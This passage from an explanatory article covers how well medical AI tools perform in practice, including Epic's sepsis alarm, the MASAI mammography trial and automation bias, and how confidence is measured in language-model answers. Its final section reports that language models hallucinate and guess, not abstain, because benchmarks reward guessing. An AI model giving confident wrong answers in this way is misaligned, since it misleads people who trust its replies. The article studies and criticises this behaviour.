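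An alarm therefore raised a patient's probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12.1%, and the absence of an alarm lowered it only to 5.4%. As with Wikipedia's filter, precision falls when cases are rarer. On a ward where 1% of patients develop sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right only about one time in fifty.

### Why other tests gave other answers

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team required evidence of organ dysfunction. At another hospital, researchers who also used diagnosis codes found an area of 0.83 for the same model.

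The timing of the scores matters even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They used the highest score from each stay before a cutoff, and varied how late that cutoff was.

| Scores that count | Area under the curve | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
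| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model looks excellent in the first row because it produced many of the scores after the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so the alarm gave staff no useful information.

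A likely reason is that the model included antibiotics among its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises and the alarm goes off for a patient the doctor is already treating. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. Staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis in 85% of cases, so the score could often reflect what they already suspected.

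Early scores are also based on less data, which would make any model less accurate. To separate this effect from leakage, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its area fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third rows, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Missing data therefore probably explains much of the Epic model's drop, and leakage some of the rest.

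The alarm can also come too late in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits. The alarm went off for 41% of patients with sepsis, but for only 14.7% when the researchers applied a six-hour time window.

Finally, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Patients with cancer or several illnesses often have abnormal vital signs and blood results for reasons other than sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to detect.

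### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company argued that the Michigan team's low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These were the patients with sepsis who set off the alarm and had not received timely antibiotics.

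Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it missed at a threshold of 6. Changing the threshold also can't improve the area under the curve, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

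Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. They set the alarm's threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
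| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site. It still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed any suspicion of sepsis, with areas under the curve between 0.80 and 0.90.

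MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed widely, so a hospital that copied Emory's 37 could miss many cases that a threshold of 14 would catch. Michigan's result looks better than it is because the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Those patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

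Another weakness of the test was that the alarms were live. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt them to do both. A false alarm could therefore help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis, which would make the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version. They would have preferred to test both versions without alerting staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms.

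### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a hospital hides the model's scores from staff, and researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The researchers can measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, how early its alarms would have come, and how many alarms each threshold would have caused. The trial also tests whether live data reach the model in the form it was designed to use.

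Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a failure that this last check exposed. Their model, built at a Toronto children's hospital, used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on held-out data but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial from August to December 2020, when it flagged every kidney.

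The new patients were younger, and more of them had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely improved the results. The main problem was that the model had learned from processed JPEG files, while the new images were PNGs. Once the researchers saved them as JPEGs, the area under the curve rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of data, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

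*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which the researchers ran before deciding whether to use it. They trained the model on about 250,000 past visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, then recorded its scores for 198,494 new visits in 2024. They judged these scores by three common definitions of sepsis, each at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity.

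| Definition (main use) | Patients with sepsis | Area under the curve | Alarms that were right | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reports) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but more of its alarms were right under Sepsis-3, by which more than twice as many patients had sepsis. Leakage seemed to be a smaller problem than in the original. Leaving out scores produced after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little difference. However, leaving out scores produced after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the area for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

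The alarm's scores were poorly calibrated, so staff could not read a score of 60 as a 60% risk. The calibration error for Sepsis-3 was 0.05, whereas giving every patient a score of zero would have produced an error of 0.029.

A silent trial can't show whether staff would respond to the alarms or whether patients would benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked Epic's model to better outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alarms went live. But the researchers counted cases using billing codes, and staff who were more alert to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alarms saved no one. Randomised trials can avoid this problem.

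How well the alarm works may also depend on who receives it. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* contrasts the 2021 Michigan study with more favourable findings by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues. Their emergency department trial sent sepsis warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors.

Silent trials have no agreed standard. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for them, such as "shadow evaluation", and calls the lack of evidence on how AI performs locally a major gap. A 2026 review found large differences in how researchers run these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some researchers reported measures that were of no use to clinicians, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. In *Clinical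 AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for studies of medical AI after development, including silent trials and monitoring in live use, and found only 18 that met their criteria.

### False alarms and staff time

Too many false alarms cause notification fatigue, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. They can also be distressing. MedCity News (2021) reported a concern that each warning left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient. The number of alerts can change even if nobody changes the threshold. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts from the original model jumped at 24 hospitals, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because operations had been cancelled.

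The number of alarms also depends on how a hospital counts them. In the four-site study, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, because the model keeps producing high scores for the same patients. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% of alarms should be right to reasonably balance alarm fatigue against better decisions. In the Massachusetts trial, the share of correct alarms did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

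A hospital can use results from a silent trial to work out how much staff time each threshold would take. The next table does this for the Massachusetts hospitals, using the Sepsis-3 definition and assuming one ten-minute check for each flagged visit.

| Per day, across all the hospitals | Lower threshold (catches 82% of cases) | Higher threshold (catches 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | 250 | 104 |
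| Sepsis cases among them | 29 | 21 |
| Staff time | 42 hours | 17 hours |

At the higher threshold, staff check five patients for each case they find, which takes 50 minutes. Moving to the lower threshold adds 146 checks a day and finds about eight more cases. Each additional case therefore takes about 19 checks, or more than three hours of staff time. This is easy to miss when looking only at the lower threshold's average, which is about nine checks per case.

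Whether three hours is too much depends on what else the staff would do with the time and how many of those patients they would have recognised as septic without an alarm. If a bedside nurse could rule out a false alarm in two minutes, each additional case would take less than 40 minutes, and the lower threshold would be much easier to justify.

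## Mammograms sorted by software and read by radiologists

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination. A second reader finds roughly 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. But a second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

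The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could be used to select which examinations need a second reader. It enrolled more than 100,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The hospital's image archive uses the software's score to assign each examination one reader or two, and the radiologists then see the same score on their screens.

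### From image to decision

1. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, and the archive randomly assigns the examination to AI-supported or standard reading.
2. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gives the examination a score from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it looks.
3. The archive puts examinations that score 10 on a worklist for two readers and all others on a worklist for one. If the program fails to produce a score, the fallback is standard reading by two radiologists.
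4. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images.
5. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then switches on marks around suspicious areas, each with its own score from 1 to 98.
6. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or refers a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. The trial's instructions were to recall the most suspicious 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

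The score is a rank, so a 10 doesn't mean that cancer is certain. The developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each whole number. In Sweden only 7% scored 10, while 21% scored 1. Lång and colleagues reported these results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
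| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |

The 7% of examinations that went to two readers contained 85% of the cancers found. However, the table leaves out cancers the radiologists missed, so it may make low scores look safer than they are.

### The evidence before and during the trial

The first stage was retrospective testing, which runs the program on stored images whose outcomes are already known. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran the program on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers (cancers that come to light between screenings). Two radiologists checked whether the program had marked the right place. In other retrospective studies, the version used in MASAI scored 87–90% of cancers found at screening, and 45%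 of interval cancers, as 10.

The second figure looks promising because radiologists had cleared all of those women, but a high score only helps if it leads a radiologist to recall the woman. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that Swiss radiologists who looked back at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 31%.

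A simulated workflow calculates what a new reading rule would have done with past examinations. In the table above, if examinations scoring 8 or 9 had also gone to two readers, the second readers would have covered 238 of the 244 cancers found, up from 208, but the reduction in first and second readings would have been 38% instead of 46%. Researchers on GEMINI, a Scottish study, simulated several ways of using AI within one screening programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

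Simulations have to assume that radiologists would make the same decisions under the new rule, but someone reading alone with a low score on the screen might take less care, or more. Even a study on live patients can miss this effect. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, acted as a third reader, and the radiologists did their own readings without seeing its results. They saw the results only at the meetings that decided on suspicious cases.

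The randomised MASAI trial captured the effect because it compared standard reading with the whole arrangement, including radiologists who saw the scores. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. They knew which group they were reading, but the women didn't know which group they were in.

The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5. The rate was 6.1, against 5.1 with standard reading, so the trial went on.

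### Cancers found and cancers missed

Two reports give the full results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which took two years of follow-up to count.

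| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated that at 50 examinations an hour, it would come to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

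The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, which they defined in advance as at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion.

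The same confidence interval means that the 12% drop could be due to chance. A breast imaging specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless called it a clinically relevant improvement. Gommers was more careful and said the study was not large enough to show superiority, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial didn't measure deaths, but Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for breast cancer mortality.

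Critics of screening worry about overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's sensitivity figures can't be used to measure overdiagnosis, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, so, apart from chance, the 65 extra cancers in the AI group would otherwise have come to light later or never.

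Hernström and colleagues reply that the extra cancers were mostly of kinds worth finding. The main concern about overdiagnosis is in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Among the most common type of these, each group had only three of the lowest grade, while the AI group had 32 of the highest grade and the other group had 20. The AI group also had more of the middle grade, 29 compared with 20, and the researchers accept that some of these may be overdiagnosed. Among invasive cancers, the lowest grade differed most, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the other. If the program mainly found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group at the next screening round, so that round should help to settle the question.

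### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

The trial's averages don't show what radiologists do when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

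| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop may exaggerate the effect of the suggestions, because the radiologists never read a mammogram without one and the two columns cover different mammograms. The test was also unusually harsh, because the AI system started with no mistakes and was then wrong on 30% of cases.

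Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made a more direct comparison. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI program while cameras tracked their eyes. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also paused on the images slightly less often when using the program.

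By contrast, on the 14 healthy cases that the program wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram for which six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI. Only two did when they saw the program's marks, which had scores of 10 and 35 out of 100. Such low scores may have reassured the readers, which could help explain the rise in specificity.

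The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in ordinary screening. In a reader study with a more ordinary mix of errors, 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Half of the 150 women in that study had cancer.

### Good probabilities, no better decisions

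To reduce automation bias, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each result (Medical Xpress, 2023). An experiment on chest X-rays shows this may not be enough. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read cases from a pool of 324 patients. Sometimes they saw an AI's probability for each condition, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both or neither. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

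The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did make them more accurate. The AI's advice helped when it gave a condition a probability near zero, but did harm when the probability was in the middle of the scale.

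Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. It uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. In simplified form, their best-fitting version is

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's result is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. An ideal radiologist would use 1 for both exponents and count only the evidence in the AI's result that they hadn't already taken into account.

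Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. Its result adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. Taken alone, though, that result raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. The radiologist in the model treats this as independent evidence and arrives at odds of 0.43^0.88 × 3.86^0.26 = 0.67, or a probability of 40%.

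This can change the decision. The median radiologist's choices implied that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss, so the cost rule gives a threshold of one third for ordering follow-up. The estimated probability that the shadow was cancer was below this threshold before the radiologist saw the AI's probability and above it afterwards.

The low exponent of 0.26 causes the opposite problem when the AI does have new evidence, because the radiologist adjusts their assessment too little. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that radiologists on average give the AI too little weight. This is compatible with Dratsch's findings, because people can rely on advice inappropriately in both ways, underusing good advice in general and still following bad advice in particular cases.

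Unless training can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its result. MASAI did neither. Lång and colleagues wanted a radiologist to make every final decision, partly because the law on AI reading alone is unsettled. They also deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms in groups of examinations where they knew cancer was rare and to look harder where they knew it was common.

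### Errors in sorting and errors on the screen

When the program scores a healthy woman too high, the error leads to a second reading and may lead to a needless recall. The radiologists in the trial could see the high score and the marks, and they often overruled them. They recalled only 39% of the women in the most suspicious 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. A missing score is also easy to handle. When the program failed on 342 examinations, two radiologists read them as usual.

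A cancer with a low score is more dangerous because the error weakens two safeguards. The archive removes the second reader, and the remaining reader sees a reassuring number and, at scores of 1 to 7, no marks. The British experiment suggests that this reader will then be more likely to miss the cancer, so a second reader would be most useful in these cases.

The remaining reader can still overrule the score. Among the first 40,000 women, single readers found 36 cancers, including six with scores of 1 to 7. But if the reader misses a cancer, nothing on the screen shows the mistake, and the woman may not develop symptoms for up to two years.

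A rough calculation suggests that removing the second reader would result in few cancers being missed. The meta-analysis and the trial's standard group together imply that a second reader finds about 9% more cancers than one reader alone. At that rate, second readers would have found about three more cancers in the 36,815 examinations that scored 1 to 9. Over the same period, AI-supported reading found 41 more cancers overall than standard reading. The estimate of three assumes that a low score doesn't make the first reader less careful.

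That assumption is hard to check in routine use because, at the same rate, second readings of 10,000 randomly chosen examinations with scores below 10 would detect only about one extra cancer.

Lång and colleagues argued that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate stayed the same. This is good evidence that radiologists weren't simply following the program's false alarms. It is little evidence against misplaced trust in low scores, which would lead to missed cancers. The later figures on interval cancers are more reassuring, but a drop in these cancers among women with high scores could offset a rise among women with low scores.

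The effect could also change over time. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' growing trust in the AI may help explain why its advantage in detection rose from 20% in the safety check to 29% in the full trial. That trust could also make radiologists more likely to accept a wrongly low score.

### Using the trial's results elsewhere

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of one program with one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they recalled only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Lång and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect technical differences to matter less than differences between radiologists, so a hospital with less experienced staff has reason to be cautious. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the trial, and the researchers say this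 requirement will probably need revising.

Studies elsewhere also found a benefit, but its size varied. In a Spanish study that kept two readers for every examination, AI raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, with slightly more recalls. In *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload*, Pickover (2026) reports that a British trial found AI could increase detection by 10.4%, and that the workload fell by about a third.

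A new version of the software needs at least a new retrospective test. The MASAI team is storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated programs on them. These tests can show whether a new version still gives high scores to the known cancers and how many examinations would go to two readers. They can't show how radiologists would respond to different scores or marks, so a large change to what radiologists see requires a new reader study or trial.

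The British researchers want developers to set thresholds so that AI programs miss fewer cancers. They also want to avoid adding marks, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Lowering the same model's threshold for showing marks would add more of them, so meeting both demands probably requires a better model.

An update to the mammography machine can also change the AI's performance. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its own patients (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Collecting enough cancer cases for such a test takes time. At MASAI's rates, a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would find about 130 cancers at screening and would learn of about 30 interval cancers only over the following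 two years.

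## Answers that language models give to people

The radiologists in MASAI saw a score with every mammogram, but people who ask a chatbot a question usually see only text, and a wrong date or diagnosis can read as fluently as a right one. To warn readers about doubtful answers, a developer first has to get a confidence score from the language model behind the chatbot. The developer then has to find a way to show the score that improves people's decisions, which has proved at least as hard.

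### Scoring an answer written in free text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every possible next token has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, it is about 0.68. This takes little computation, but it works only if the company running the model releases the probabilities. The answer's probability also depends on its exact wording, so "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" get different probabilities, and long answers tend to get lower ones than short answers.

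Token probabilities can also be much too high. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. The average token probability for the chosen piece was 0.97, but only 53% of the choices were right.

A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence. When Poelitz and colleagues had the model divide its confidence among the pieces in a separate step, the expected calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The ranking was still weak, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.65. The stated uncertainty rose, as it should, when instructions were vaguer, but it barely changed when the set contained easily confused pieces, which raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

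A trained estimator is a second model that learns from past answers marked right or wrong, much as AlphaFold's extra network learned to forecast the LDDT. It can use the text of the answer or the language model's internal values. Its weakness is that it depends on the examples it learns from. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built an estimator for a simpler kind of model, which predicts people's incomes, and the best version was right only 66% of the time. They trained it on the same data as the income model, which was right on 90% of those cases but only 80% of new ones. The estimator therefore learned from fewer errors than it would meet in use, and perhaps from different ones.

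### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so a developer can ask the same question ten times and see how much the answers vary. Counting exact wordings would exaggerate the variation, so semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, first groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. "He was born in France" and "He was born in Lyon" go in different groups, because being born in France doesn't imply being born in Lyon.

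If the groups contain shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the answers, the entropy is

−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose ten answers to a question about someone's birthplace split as follows.

| Answer | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Paris | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Geneva | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The total is 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy based on natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. If the ten answers above were all worded differently, an entropy based on wording would also be 2.30, wrongly indicating maximum uncertainty.

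The share of the largest group, 0.7, can serve as the confidence in "Lyon", while the entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. The entropy would be 0.61 if the other three samples all named Paris, and 0.94 if they named three different cities. Both measures are rough with only ten samples, and ten samples take about ten times as much computing as a single answer. For longer replies, Hu and colleagues describe splitting the text into separate factual claims and scoring each one.

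Repeated sampling detects guessing when the guesses vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. When they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. Ten answers in two groups have an entropy of at most 0.69, so this question would look safer than the question about the birthplace. If the model had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero.

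The other methods are likely to miss such errors too. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text can give it a high token probability and a high stated confidence. A trained estimator can catch the error only if it was trained on similar errors. Otherwise, detecting a consistent mistake requires something outside the model, such as a reliable document or a calculation.

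### Why models guess

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

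Later training is supposed to correct this, partly by teaching the model to answer "I don't know". But developers choose between models using tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

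OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below show the same results scored with different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 per error | −4 | −51 |
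| Points with a penalty of 3 per error | −56 | −201 |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins, despite making almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

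*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* and simplifying gives *p* > *t*. This is the same cost rule as for Wikipedia edits, with the penalty as the cost of a false alarm. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits every use, since a wrong birthday matters less than a wrong drug dose, but they argue that stating the penalty makes the exact choice less important. A model that is told the penalty can adjust to it, so the same model could do best at every threshold. They want established benchmarks to use this scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

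Better scoring would not solve a problem with training. Hu and colleagues point out that teaching a model to abstain can make it abstain on questions it could answer correctly, while training it only on correct answers makes it more likely to guess.

### How overconfident recent models are

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the proposed scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. All four models abstained more often when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

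A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when a model was more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The questions are obscure, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so the models would probably do better on everyday ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which need their own tests.

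The researchers tried a simple precaution: the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated penalty, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who used it would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard. With the penalty stated, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where the instructions ruled out abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

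Models also rarely ask for clarification when a request is unclear. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for it on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, and they acted on most of the instructions they were least sure about. A person reading their replies would therefore get little warning that the model was unsure.

### What people do with answers and explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, the gap between readers' confidence and the models' confidence narrowed.

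Professional training only partly protects people from a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

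The result fits the automation bias found among radiologists, but part of the gap may exist because the doctors given flawed advice also missed out on good advice for three cases. The study can't separate the two effects because no group worked without AI.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) includes that missing comparison for 15 cases, each either cancer or benign. The averages below come from its results for individual cases.

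| | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cases where the AI was right | 52% | 77% |
| 3 cases where the AI was wrong | 57% | 27% |

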